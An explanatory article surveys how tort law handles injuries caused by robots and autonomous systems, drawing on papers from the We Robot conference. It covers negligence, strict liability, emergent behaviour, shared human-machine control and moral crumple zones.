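# Liability for Harm Caused by Robots and Autonomous Systems: The Debate at the We Robot Conference

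## What is We Robot, and what liability law did its first papers start from?

We Robot is an annual conference on the law and policy of robotics and artificial intelligence. Three legal scholars, Michael Froomkin, Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr, founded it so that lawyers and engineers could think early about the conflicts robots would bring, according to the journalist Wendy Grossman's *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (netwars, 2026). It first met at the University of Miami School of Law on 21 and 22 April 2012. The pandemic later pushed the conference into September, and the organisers skipped 2024 to return to April. The Berlin meeting of 24–25 April 2026 was therefore the fourteenth. Its programme still included a panel on liability, titled "Reimagining Accountability" (We Robot, 2026).

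Participants read the papers in advance. In most sessions a discussant, not the author, sums up the paper and criticises it, then the authors reply briefly and the audience asks questions. The organisers describe this format in the University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2021 Program* (2021). The papers are drafts, so a published version can differ from the one discussed at the conference.

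The programme, the University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2012* (2012), lists a paper on liability for the first afternoon, by F. Patrick Hubbard, a torts professor at the University of South Carolina, with Samir Chopra as discussant. Hubbard argued that ordinary American tort law could handle robots. The next day's panel on military robots included criminal responsibility.

### Negligence, defects and strict liability

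A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The usual tort in injury cases is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks. The injured person, called the plaintiff, has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. In the basic sense, a breach causes an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. Courts judge this as of when the defendant acted, so later knowledge does not count.

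How much care is reasonable? In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put an answer into algebra, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Someone who omits the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company plans to sell 10,000 delivery robots and considers adding a second proximity sensor at $40 per robot. The sensor would reduce the share of robots that injure a pedestrian during their working life from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. An average injury costs $75,000. The sensor lowers the probability of injury by 0.0008, so it saves an expected 0.0008 × $75,000 = $60 per robot. Because this is more than $40, leaving the sensor out is negligent. Over the whole fleet, the company would spend $400,000 to prevent eight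 injuries costing $600,000. If the sensor cost $90, the company could leave it out, and the ten injured pedestrians would have no claim based on its absence. Even with the $40 sensor, the robots would still injure two people, who could not recover damages by arguing that the company should have used a better one.

*Sophisticated Robots* (Hubbard 2014), the published version of Hubbard's conference paper, states the same test as a comparison of accident costs with safety costs. In a footnote on car shoulder harnesses, Hubbard adds that each foreseeable injury must be discounted by the probability that it will occur, which makes his version consistent with Hand's.

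Product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for defective products, uses similar reasoning for two of its three kinds of defect. Under the risk-utility test, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks at a cost below that of the injuries it prevented. The cost includes extra manufacturing expense, lost usefulness, and any new dangers the change creates. Putting a car's fuel tank at the rear, for instance, may make fires less common in side collisions but more common in rear ones. The sensor example would therefore work equally well as a design claim. In practice the plaintiff has to propose a specific alternative, usually through a paid expert. Courts assess warnings and instructions in the same way, considering a better warning instead of a better design.

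For manufacturing defects, by contrast, liability is strict, which means it doesn't require proof of carelessness. If the blueprint specifies four bolts and one unit leaves the factory with three, that unit is defective however careful the quality control was. Wholesalers and retailers are also strictly liable, even for a badly designed product they had no part in designing. Outside product law, people who carry on "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting are strictly liable for the resulting harm. Hubbard thinks a court might put the use of an experimental driverless vehicle in that category, but the argument weakens as such vehicles become common, because the category excludes common activities.

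Misuse of a product does not automatically excuse its manufacturer from liability. Drunk driving is foreseeable, for example, so a carmaker must design doors that stay shut in a crash if it can do so cost-effectively, even when the driver is drunk.

### Hubbard's defence of the existing system

The University of Miami School of Law's *Video Archive of We Robot 2012* (2012) lists Hubbard's draft with video and audio recordings of its discussion. According to the law professor Josh Blackman's live notes on the session, *Regulation of Liability For Risks of Physical Injury From "Sophisticated Robots"* (2012), Chopra opened with injuries from the emergent behaviour of robots that coordinate with one another. He then covered the difficulty of proving a defect, the division of fault among component suppliers, employers' liability, federal standards and licensing. The *Florida Law Review* article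 of September 2014 covers all of these topics, but Hubbard may have changed position on one point. Blackman's notes pair coding errors with strict liability. In the article, Hubbard prefers to treat a coding error as a design defect, judged by costs and benefits, because a flowchart is less exact than a blueprint and because the same code runs in every unit sold.

Hubbard uses "sophisticated" to describe large, mobile robots with more autonomy, intelligence and interconnection than those of his day. Robots in 2014 were safe mostly because engineers fenced them off, made them stop when a person came close, or kept a human in control. These precautions also made the robots less useful. Hubbard expected society to relax them and accept some additional injuries in exchange for more useful robots, much as it accepted cars despite the deaths they caused.

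Hubbard's case for leaving the law alone starts from how the law defines wrongdoing. A seller must pay only when a safer design would have cost less than the injuries it would have prevented. This rule gives companies a reason to buy every precaution that is worth its price, but no others. Hubbard acknowledges that it leaves victims uncompensated when their accidents were too expensive to prevent.

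Hubbard then applies the rule to automated cars. Even if a car that combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring is safer overall than a car without them, its maker is still liable if a reasonable alternative version of the system would have prevented the injury. Otherwise, he says, makers would lose any incentive to improve the system. But if the system is as safe overall as the proposed alternative, it doesn't matter that the alternative, or a human driver, would have avoided this particular crash.

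Software complicates the test because engineers who find a bug after an accident can often fix it cheaply, and the fix looks like proof of a reasonable alternative design. Hubbard would let the maker reply that a reasonable programmer could not have found the bug by the time of sale. He also expects connectivity to widen the maker's duties. A company that can message every car it has sold can warn drivers at little cost, so courts will expect warnings more often and might come to expect software updates as well.

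Hubbard cites history as evidence that liability and innovation can coexist. People have long sued over lifts, escalators and vending machines, but their use still spread. Between 1.2 and 1.5 million industrial robots were in operation at the end of 2012, and injured workers who sued the manufacturers had mostly lost. Car makers faced suits over cruise control, and Toyota recalled 1.9 million vehicles over a software fault, yet the industry kept adding computers to its cars. Intuitive Surgical, the maker of the da Vinci surgical system, faced about fifty product liability suits and remained successful.

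This record shows that tort suits did not stop automation. It is weaker evidence that the balance was right, since nobody knows which products companies abandoned or how many people with good claims never sued. The industrial cases are also an awkward precedent for the robots Hubbard writes about, which work outside factories. He himself suggests that the cases failed partly because safe design is easy in a controlled factory.

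Hubbard himself describes some of the difficulties victims face. Product suits need experts, and plaintiffs' lawyers, who typically advance the expenses and get paid only if they win, turn down cases with small damages. A person with a minor injury can afford to sue a careless driver, because jurors understand driving. If the car was driving itself, the same person may have no suit worth bringing, even if the car was defective. Emergent behaviour and communication between vehicles make proof harder, though data from the car's memory may help. Hubbard responds that plaintiffs who cannot prove breach and causation have been losing their cases for centuries.

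Hubbard nonetheless rejects every major proposed reform, whether it favours victims or manufacturers. One proposal was a fund, modelled on compensation for childhood vaccine injuries, that car distributors would finance in return for immunity from lawsuits. Hubbard objects that its supporters had not settled what it would cover, including whether it would pay for crashes due to bad weather or human error, or for pain and suffering. He says nobody can evaluate the scheme without those details.

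Others wanted manufacturers of driverless cars to be strictly liable for crashes, because the need for expert evidence would make ordinary product suits too expensive for victims. Hubbard replies that expensive litigation has always defeated some claims, and that strict liability for a speculative technology needs more justification than that. He also points to 1964, when the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of the law, adopted strict liability for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to users. It supplied no clear test for this, and courts gradually returned to weighing costs and benefits. Making manufacturers pay for all driverless-car accidents would avoid the vagueness, but Hubbard thinks the expense would severely hinder innovation while human drivers still shared the road. If legislators want to spread losses,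 he would rather they adopt no-fault car insurance, which needs no test of wrongdoing and costs less to administer.

The best-known proposal on the manufacturers' side predates We Robot and came from one of the conference's founders. Calo (2011) reported a belief that robotics was where the personal computer business had been in the 1970s. He proposed immunity for makers of "open" robots, which owners can adapt to new uses. In a 2009 post for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), he had explained that robot makers could not simply disclaim responsibility as software companies do, because a robot that crashes may hit someone, while a word processor that crashes loses a document.

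Hubbard doubts that immunity for sellers would achieve its purpose. Buyers would still pay for accidents through damages or insurance premiums, and so would buy fewer robots. If the legislature protected buyers too, victims would subsidise a technology from which others profit. He adds that existing immunities usually come with safety regulation and some other form of compensation, and that proposals for robots generally lack both. This criticism applies less to Calo than to the others, since by Hubbard's account Calo raised the possibility of compulsory insurance for robot owners.

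Hubbard also objects to federal preemption, under which national safety standards would displace state tort claims. He argues that it would not deliver certainty, since the Supreme Court had held that a federal standard on air bags displaced such claims but, eleven years later, that one on rear seat belts did not. He also worries about capture, in which an industry with money and lawyers comes to dominate its regulator.

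His most general complaint is that reformers assume a problem and then fail to show that their remedy strikes a better balance. In *Liability for robots I*, which is not a We Robot paper, Guerra (2021) noted that several legal and economic scholars still wanted to rethink remedies for robot accidents and that no general formulation of liability yet existed.

### What practitioners made of the same law

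The second We Robot, held at Stanford on 8–9 April 2013, was subtitled "Getting Down To Business". Stephen Wu, a practising lawyer, presented *Risk Management in Commercializing Robots*, a guide for companies that might be sued. Kate Darling reports in *We Robot Conference* (Robohub, 2013) that Wu surveyed the legal theories a plaintiff could use and then discussed juries. He used the Ford Pinto and the painkiller Vioxx to warn that a company's own cost-benefit analysis can enrage jurors if it weighs human lives, and that angry jurors award very large sums.

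Under Hand's formula, a manufacturer should compare the price of a sensor with the cost of the injuries it would prevent, but a manufacturer that writes the comparison down may face heavy damages from a jury for having done so. Wu advised companies to go beyond both legal requirements and industry practice, and to keep records of the effort. A company that follows this advice will sometimes spend more on safety than the formula requires, which is not the efficient result that Hubbard expects from the rules. Hubbard criticised Wu's paper for relying on extreme and occasionally misleading examples, including the $125 million punitive award in the Pinto case. Neither of them offered figures on how often robot makers had faced such juries.

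Wu also thought that manufacturers underestimated the risks of hacking and unreliable suppliers. When the audience asked which of these issues were special to robots, he and his commentator, Julie Martin, agreed that the general questions were not unique to robots, though Martin suspected that people might react more viscerally to a robot. Another questioner asked about automated cars that were twice as good as human drivers but still killed people. Wu expected manufacturers to talk about the lives the cars saved.

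Wu later turned his advice into a programme in *AI Product Liability Issues and Associated Risk Management*, a book excerpt that is not a We Robot paper. He tells companies to first analyse what could go wrong, how often and how badly, then change the design accordingly and follow international safety standards. Complying with the standards may not protect a company from liability, but it makes the safety programme more credible. Records from the design period matter because jurors may dismiss a witness's unsupported testimony as self-serving.

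The other standard tool is insurance, which Hubbard and the practitioners both discuss. Hubbard argues that a company that cannot predict individual lawsuits can still buy a policy and use the premium as a fairly reliable estimate of its liability costs. But insurers set premiums from past claims, and a new kind of robot has none. He concedes that cover may be expensive or hard to get.

Commercial drones were the test case at the 2014 meeting. The University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2014 Program* (2014) lists four authors from outside the universities for *Risk, Product Liability Trends, Triggers, and Insurance in Commercial Aerial Robots*: David Breyer of Digital Risk Resources, Donna Dulo of the US Department of Defense, and Gale Townsley and Wu from law firms. Their abstract describes the risk to drone makers and operators as "entirely unknown" for lack of historical data. They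 expected familiar claims of negligence, strict product liability, breach of warranty, and unfair or deceptive trade practices, but they lacked a usable value for *P*. Instead, they used mainly military accident records, along with mishaps in American civil airspace. Military records are at best a rough guide to the risk of flying a camera drone over a suburb. They also discussed cover from domestic insurers and the Lloyd's of London market. Wu, citing the drone paper in his later excerpt, expected insurers to start from comparable conventional products and write custom policies, with standard cover and lower premiums to follow as more carriers entered the market.

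## Does unpredictable behaviour make fault impossible to prove?

Years of commercial flying could eventually give drone insurers a value for *P*, the probability of harm. For some machines, experience might never supply one. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that a system's makers did not specify and could not predict in detail. If it injures someone, the maker has an obvious defence:

1. A defendant is negligent only if a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen the harm.
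2. Some autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs that select some of their own actions without a person directing each one, cause harm by doing things that nobody foresaw.
3. When that happens, nobody was negligent.

The victim then faces a liability gap, in which no person or company meets the legal conditions for being held liable for the injury.

Judge Curtis Karnow took up the problem at the second We Robot, in April 2013. The schedule in Robohub's *We Robot* (2013) lists his paper as "The Application of Traditional Tort Theory to Machine Learning", with Woodrow Barfield as commentator. The final version became a chapter of the book *Robot Law* (2016). In the abstract of *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, Karnow (2013) treats foreseeability as central to tort liability. He suggests that negligence and strict liability are both probably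 insufficient to hold companies that sell or employ autonomous robots liable. His definition of "autonomous" excludes the drones of the time, even armed ones, so the gap he describes lay mostly in the future. He speculates that tort law may eventually cover the actions of robotic intelligence, and that its tests will change when it does.

Strict liability could fail too, even though it requires no proof of carelessness. Calo (2015) points out in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* that a plaintiff must still show that the defendant caused the injury in the legal sense, which depends largely on whether the injury was foreseeable.

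### What has to be foreseeable

The defence is incomplete because behaviour that nobody foresaw can still cause foreseeable harm. A reasonable person might also have foreseen the behaviour, even though nobody did.

In February 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to help her. Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, suggest that the designers may never have considered this case, because sleeping on a floor mat is more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas. But a court would ask what a reasonable company selling vacuum cleaners in South Korea would have foreseen. That company would know that some customers sleep on the floor. It would not need to predict the robot's route across the room to realise that the robot might suck in somebody's hair.

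Whether a harm counts as foreseeable can depend on how generally it is described. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, which is not a We Robot paper, expects plaintiffs to describe the risk broadly and defendants to insist on the particular chain of events. American courts may consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach was the "proximate cause" of the injury, meaning closely enough connected to it to justify liability. By Abungu's account, Gabriel Weil wants judges deciding proximate cause to ask only whether the developer could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. Maarten Herbosch would also accept a foreseeable category of harm. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues find it unclear what courts will do, and Abungu notes that two judges could disagree about the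 same accident.

If courts accept the broad description, Hand's formula becomes usable again. Suppose a company runs delivery robots for a million hours of trials and records twenty collisions, each with a different cause. The company cannot predict the cause of the next collision, but if conditions stay the same, it can expect roughly twenty collisions in the next million hours, which is enough to estimate *P*. Some precautions, such as a lower top speed, softer bodywork or a smaller delivery area, work whatever the cause. The company is negligent if it omits one that costs less than the injuries it would prevent.

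If no precaution was worth its cost, the company is not negligent, even though it knew that injuries would happen. The victim of an emergent failure may therefore lose even though the harm was foreseeable, because nobody can identify a precaution that the company should have paid for.

### Emergence and the work of many hands

Calo thinks some cases will strain foreseeability itself. He presented a draft, "Robotics and the New Cyberlaw", on 5 April 2014, with the law professor David Post as discussant, according to the University of Miami School of Law's programme. A preview in Robohub's *WeRobot2014 conference and the diffusion of robots into society* (2014) lists embodiment, emergence and "social meaning" as the three features that the draft treated as distinctive of robots. The 2015 article calls the third feature "social valence", people's tendency to react to robots as social actors.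 Calo prefers "emergence" to "autonomy" there because he sees little to gain from pretending that the robots of his day intended anything.

Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars, Thinking Machines Will Test Limits Of Tort Law* includes an example from Calo in which "something goes wrong, but there's no perpetrator." A hybrid car is designed to prioritise efficiency, and its software learns that the car runs most efficiently when it starts the day with a full battery. One night the owners forget to plug it in, so the software runs the petrol engine to charge the battery. In a closed garage, the exhaust could kill the people asleep in the house.

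This example is less of a problem for negligence law than it seems. The danger of running an engine in a closed garage is familiar, and preventing the software from starting an unattended car's engine would probably cost little. A court could find the harm foreseeable even if no one had predicted the charging strategy. The defence succeeds only if the court defines the risk as narrowly as the carmaker would like.

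Calo's argument is stronger when several systems interact. He cites the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010 and a book that Amazon listed for millions of dollars, and attributes both to programs responding unpredictably to one another. He writes that in such cases a useful technology may "legitimately surprise all involved", and the law may need something other than foreseeability to assess liability. He expects tort law to borrow from financial and environmental regulation, which uses default rules and liability rules to keep the overall risk tolerable. However, his examples involve money, and he does not show that physical injuries of this kind are common.

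In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), a response that is not itself a We Robot paper, the Yale constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin accepts that emergence makes harm harder to foresee, but he attributes the difficulty only partly to learning algorithms. He writes that some injury at some point is foreseeable whenever a new technology arrives, but how and when it occurs may not be foreseeable to each possible defendant. These include the owner, operator, retailer, hardware designer, operating system designer and any number of programmers. Outsiders add apps and modifications, updates arrive over the internet, and each contributor can truthfully say that he did not know what the others' code would do.

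Balkin also predicts that people will play down emergence when a system produces something they can own, and emphasise it when the system does damage. Calo gives an example of such a product, a patentable toothbrush that Gillette reportedly developed using software with emergent properties. A company that claims credit for such an invention is in a weak position to deny responsibility when the same software hurts someone.

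### Fault as a failure to test and to tell

Smart and colleagues, two roboticists and a law professor, argue that even if nobody can fully control what a robot does, its makers could have tested it more thoroughly and told one another, and their customers, about its limits. They call this an "education theory of fault". Their public listing for the 2021 article, posted that May, doesn't mention a conference, and a footnote in the article cites a related paper they gave in 2018 at a conference on AI, ethics and society. Neither gives a date for any discussion of a draft at We Robot.

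They begin by explaining why robots surprise people. Software is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. But a robot runs several programs at once on sensor data from a changing world. Engineers can model a household thermostat with three parameters, and a small turn of the dial produces a small change in heat. A modern neural network has millions of parameters, and nobody can predict what a small change in its input will do without trying it. Robots also classify things differently from people. A person in a red shirt and an apple may both appear to a camera as patches of red pixels.

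The article cites Harry Surden and Mary-Anne Williams's *Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars* (2016) for the claim that such systems can behave unpredictably. Surden and Williams discuss people in the street, who may find a self-driving car's next move harder to predict than a human driver's. But a car can confuse pedestrians while doing exactly what its engineers expect, in which case the engineers cannot argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

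Smart and colleagues divide the people involved into developers, who make low-level technology such as detection software; procurers, who assemble it into a product for a particular use; and end-users. For a car, these are roughly the supplier of the vision system, the carmaker and the driver. The article illustrates its four kinds of failure with the crash that killed Joshua Brown on 7 May 2016 while his Tesla was using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. According to the article, Brown was watching a film and the sensor system mistook a truck for a cloud.

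Mistaking the truck for a cloud was a *syntactic* failure, which means the system identified something in the world incorrectly. Cameras only measure light, and software estimates from that light whether a truck is there. Developers cannot eliminate such errors, but they can look for them and tell procurers what they find. A *semantic* failure is a mistake in translating human intentions into software. The carmaker wants the car to detect everything it might hit. A human driver understands that instruction at once, but the software needs numerical thresholds for what counts as an object. If the supplier and the carmaker never discuss those thresholds, the software may not count a white truck against a bright sky as an object.

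A *testing* failure is a missing or badly conducted test, in this case a test with white objects lit from behind. Smart and colleagues blame the developer for most testing failures, but the procurer may share the blame if it did not describe all the conditions in which it wanted to use the system. The *warning* failure was that the driver was not told the sensors were inadequate when the sun was in certain positions.

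To prevent these failures, each party has to tell the others certain things:

| Who must explain | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Procurers | How the sensors and software may misidentify things |
| Procurers | Developers | What the system must do and in which conditions, in terms its sensors can measure |
| Developers | Procurers | How the code translates those requirements into algorithms and thresholds |
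| Procurers | End-users | Where the product is safe to use, and which dangers users can reasonably avoid |

Users have duties too, though lighter ones. They may be at fault if they describe their needs wrongly, or if they ignore a clear warning and use a robot in untested surroundings. But a warning is useful only if people can act on it. Ford's engineers dozed off so often while monitoring the company's self-driving cars that Ford announced it would skip the level of automation at which a driver must be ready to take over. If a handover cannot work, Smart and colleagues would make the procurer design the car to be safe without one or start the design again. This would keep the driver from becoming what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure he could barely control.

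The theory could have helped Brown's family prove negligence by showing them what evidence to look for. A test set is a record, so a plaintiff's expert can check whether it included white objects against a bright sky. A developer that never ran such a test can know this and warn the carmaker. Smart and colleagues call such gaps "known unknowns" and regard only "unknown unknowns" as truly unforeseeable.

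The theory is less helpful in deciding which tests a company should have run. Nobody can test everything, and developers usually weigh the cost of a test against the likelihood of the condition it covers. This applies Hand's formula to tests, so it again requires estimating how likely an unfamiliar condition is, which is difficult. After a crash, the missing test will also look more obvious than it did before. Smart and colleagues call their theory a provocation that needs much more work. They do not know which tests matter most or how to ensure that simulator results hold on a real street, and they accept that strict liability may be better in some contexts.

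### Paying without fault, or inferring it

In *Machines Without Principals*, an article from outside We Robot, David Vladeck (2014) describes existing machines as instruments of people and companies, and says that anyone who helped to map out a machine's decisions may be held responsible for the harm it does. He thinks fully autonomous machines may be different. For driverless-car accidents in which nobody can establish fault, he favours strict liability, which would spare victims the search for a test that should have been run.

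Smart and colleagues quote his four reasons. First, people injured through no fault of their own deserve redress. Second, the car's creators can absorb the cost or spread it through the price, while the victim cannot. Third, everyone saves the expense of litigating over a fault that nobody can find. Fourth, a predictable rule may encourage innovation better than a "quixotic search" for someone to blame.

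Balkin fears the opposite effect on innovation, as did Hubbard in his defence of existing law, but none of them offers figures that would settle the matter. Vladeck's point about spreading the cost is stronger, because a carmaker can build an insurance premium into the price of every car. He acknowledges that the parts most prone to undetectable failure, such as the sensors and the driving computer, may come from other companies. Strict liability would ensure that the victim is compensated, but the companies would still have to divide the cost among themselves.

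In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2020), Bryan Casey would keep negligence but change how plaintiffs prove it. The title plays on *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", a doctrine that lets courts infer negligence from the accident. In the classic English case, from 1863, a barrel fell out of a warehouse window and hit a passer-by. Barrels do not normally fall out of warehouse windows if the owner is careful, so the victim did not have to show what had gone wrong inside. Casey does not think "strict" products liability avoids the problem, and he calls it a "zombie regime". Hubbard's account of courts drifting back to weighing costs and benefits gives that description some support.

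The doctrine suits robot accidents because the company usually knows far more than the victim about what happened. But Calo's 2015 article points out that a plaintiff must first show that the defendant had "exclusive control" of whatever caused the injury. If several robots help to diagnose and treat a hospital patient, control may be divided among the hospital, the manufacturers and the programmers, or nobody may effectively have it. Courts would then have to decide how seriously to take the requirement. The inference also depends on the belief that careful people seldom have such accidents, which a company that pleads emergence will deny.

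Vladeck had considered a similar inference. He suggested that courts might treat the accident as proof of a defect even when there was "compelling evidence" against one. This would amount to strict liability, because the company could not avoid liability by proving that it was careful. If it could, its victims would remain uncompensated, as they would under ordinary negligence.

### Balloons, trains and AI agents

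AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little or no supervision, have revived the argument. Abungu imagines one that controls a home's appliances and starts a fire by turning on the stove while the resident is asleep. He rejects the premise that such systems are unpredictable by nature, arguing that developers choose designs that favour accuracy and efficiency over behaviour that people can interpret and predict. He concludes that developers should not escape liability by citing unpredictability that they created.

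In states where judges still rely heavily on foreseeability to decide whether a duty of care exists, he proposes that they accept as a general matter that agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Courts would then examine foreseeability in detail only when deciding breach and proximate cause. This would stop judges from dismissing claims merely because the accident was strange, but it would not show that the developer was careless. The jury would still have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. A more predictable system may also be less useful, and Hand's formula counts lost usefulness as part of the burden of a precaution. Petros Terzis's 2019 paper, *The Reasonable Coder*, is named after this hypothetical reasonable developer.

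Veronica Paternolli and Calo returned to the choice between negligence and strict liability in Berlin on 25 April 2026, with "Shadows Work & Protocols: A Contingent Case for Negligence in Agentic AI". We Robot's programme lists Hartzog as the discussant. Wendy Grossman describes the argument in *The railway and the balloon* (net.wars, 2026). In the nineteenth century, American law made balloonists strictly liable because nobody could control where a balloon came down. A balloonist who crashed in someone's yard had to pay even if he had done everything possible to avoid crashing. Railways disrupted life far more but behaved more predictably, and their owners were liable only for negligence.

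Courts held balloon owners liable more often because balloons could not be controlled. If agents resemble balloons, their unpredictability is a reason for strict liability, which makes it harder to use emergent behaviour as a defence.

Paternolli and Calo would let AI companies have the more lenient negligence rule if they used agents to relieve people of "shadow work", instead of displacing workers and concentrating wealth. Shadow work is their name for the chores that businesses have passed to customers over decades, such as retrieving bank statements and pumping petrol. Net.wars is sceptical, because web browsers and search engines came with similar promises and now serve their owners. The condition would also be hard to enforce in court. A judge in an injury case can examine how a company tested its agent, but would struggle to decide whether the company had taken over enough chores to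 deserve the more lenient rule. Legislators could more plausibly impose such a condition.

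## Who should pay when people, machines and companies share control?

Many systems that select their own actions still have a person who can overrule them, such as a driver, pilot or doctor. Engineers call this keeping a human "in the loop". Someone injured by such a system could sue that person as well as the company that built it, and the company could blame that person for the harm.

Jason Millar, a philosopher and engineer, and Ian Kerr addressed this question at the first We Robot, on 22 April 2012, with Michael Froomkin as discussant. Their main example was Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten the two best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and that IBM was adapting for medicine. *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, the version published in the book *Robot Law* (2016), calls a robot an expert if strong evidence shows that it performs a well-defined task better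 than the average human expert. Doctors are supposed to choose the treatment with the best evidence behind it. Millar and Kerr argue that, by the same reasoning, an expert robot should prevail when it disagrees with a doctor and there is no time to find out why, and that a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be right was lucky.

They imagine a robot that is right nine times out of ten and a doctor who is right seven times out of ten. Suppose both examine the same 1,000 patients. The robot diagnoses 900 correctly and the doctor 700, including 650 whom both diagnose correctly. The robot alone is then right about 250 patients and the doctor alone about 50, so always following the doctor would produce 200 fewer correct diagnoses than always following the robot. But if a hospital could recognise some of those 50 patients in advance, perhaps because they share a rare condition, it would do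 better by letting the doctor decide their cases. The argument therefore counts against giving doctors a general right to overrule the robot, but not against letting them do so in cases where they have the better record.

A patient whom the robot misdiagnoses could bring a product liability claim, but that requires a defect, and Millar and Kerr see none in the usual sense when a robot with an excellent record gets one case wrong. (The 2012 draft may have put this differently, since Kerr asks in his summary of it, *Delegation, Relinquishment and Responsibility*, who is liable when an expert robot "malfunctions".) The patient could instead sue the hospital for negligence. If a doctor had made the diagnosis, other doctors would testify about whether her reasoning was sound. But nobody may be able to reconstruct the robot's reasoning, so the hospital can only cite the robot's record. A court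 might well accept that record as proof that relying on the robot was reasonable, and the patient would then get nothing unless the law adopted something like Vladeck's strict liability.

Bryant Walker Smith, a Stanford fellow who worked on driverless cars, was more concerned with sellers. He explored whether selling such products places "longer and higher" legal duties on a company, according to a press report excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Rise of robots means rethinking our laws*. Blackman (2013), in *The Threat To Robo-Cars*, recalls commenting on Smith's paper "Human Factors in Robotic Torts" at the Stanford meeting on 8 April.

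Stanford CIS's *Lawyering Up for Autonomy* includes Smith's later example of how automation can shift liability to manufacturers. Today, when one car hits the side of another at a junction, the driver who ignored the signal usually gets the blame. If the other car was automated, its occupant might also sue the manufacturer for failing to foresee and avoid the collision. Smith thought automation might prevent 95% of certain accidents while increasing manufacturers' exposure in the remaining 5%. Manufacturers could then pay more even as the total cost of accidents fell.

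### The person nearest the machine

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, was worried about responsibility moving the other way, from companies to individuals. She presented "Moral Crumple Zones" on 1 April 2016, with Rebecca Crootof as discussant. In Elish's metaphor, a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. According to the abstract, in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, her examples would come from aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare. The published article, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), leaves out warfare and adds self-driving cars.

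Elish begins with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The automatic system shut the reactor down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The backup supply failed because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

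Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had ignored the clogging for weeks, and designers had built a control room that did not show operators what they needed to know. The operators took the blame for decisions they made with wrong information.

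The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had enough information to save their aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two junior pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft in control. One of them raised the nose, which stalled the aircraft, when he should have lowered it to recover. When the nose was very high, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action set off the alarm. At one point the two pilots were moving their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel the other's movements. Airbus knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this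 aircraft.

Elish uses this crash to show how rules can assign blame in advance. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When an accident results from the way pilot and autopilot interact, the autopilot is not at fault under the certification rules, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

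Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. Elish offers two explanations for why the press blamed the computer. First, the technicians could not have known about the fault, except from patients who felt pain. Second, by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

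A few famous accidents can show that operators sometimes take too much of the blame, but not how often. Elish chose her main cases to illustrate this idea and drew on existing histories and press coverage. The Therac-25 comparison suggests that early publicity makes misplaced blame more likely, but testing this would require a larger sample that includes obscure accidents. Elish says she is studying how people, particularly Americans, perceive blame, and is not analysing legal liability. But she thinks these perceptions can influence official investigations and may keep people from suing over accidents they believe were their own fault.

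The article opens with a case in which legal responsibility and public blame partly differed. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car's software did not recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's system also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Before federal investigators reported any of this, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

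Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

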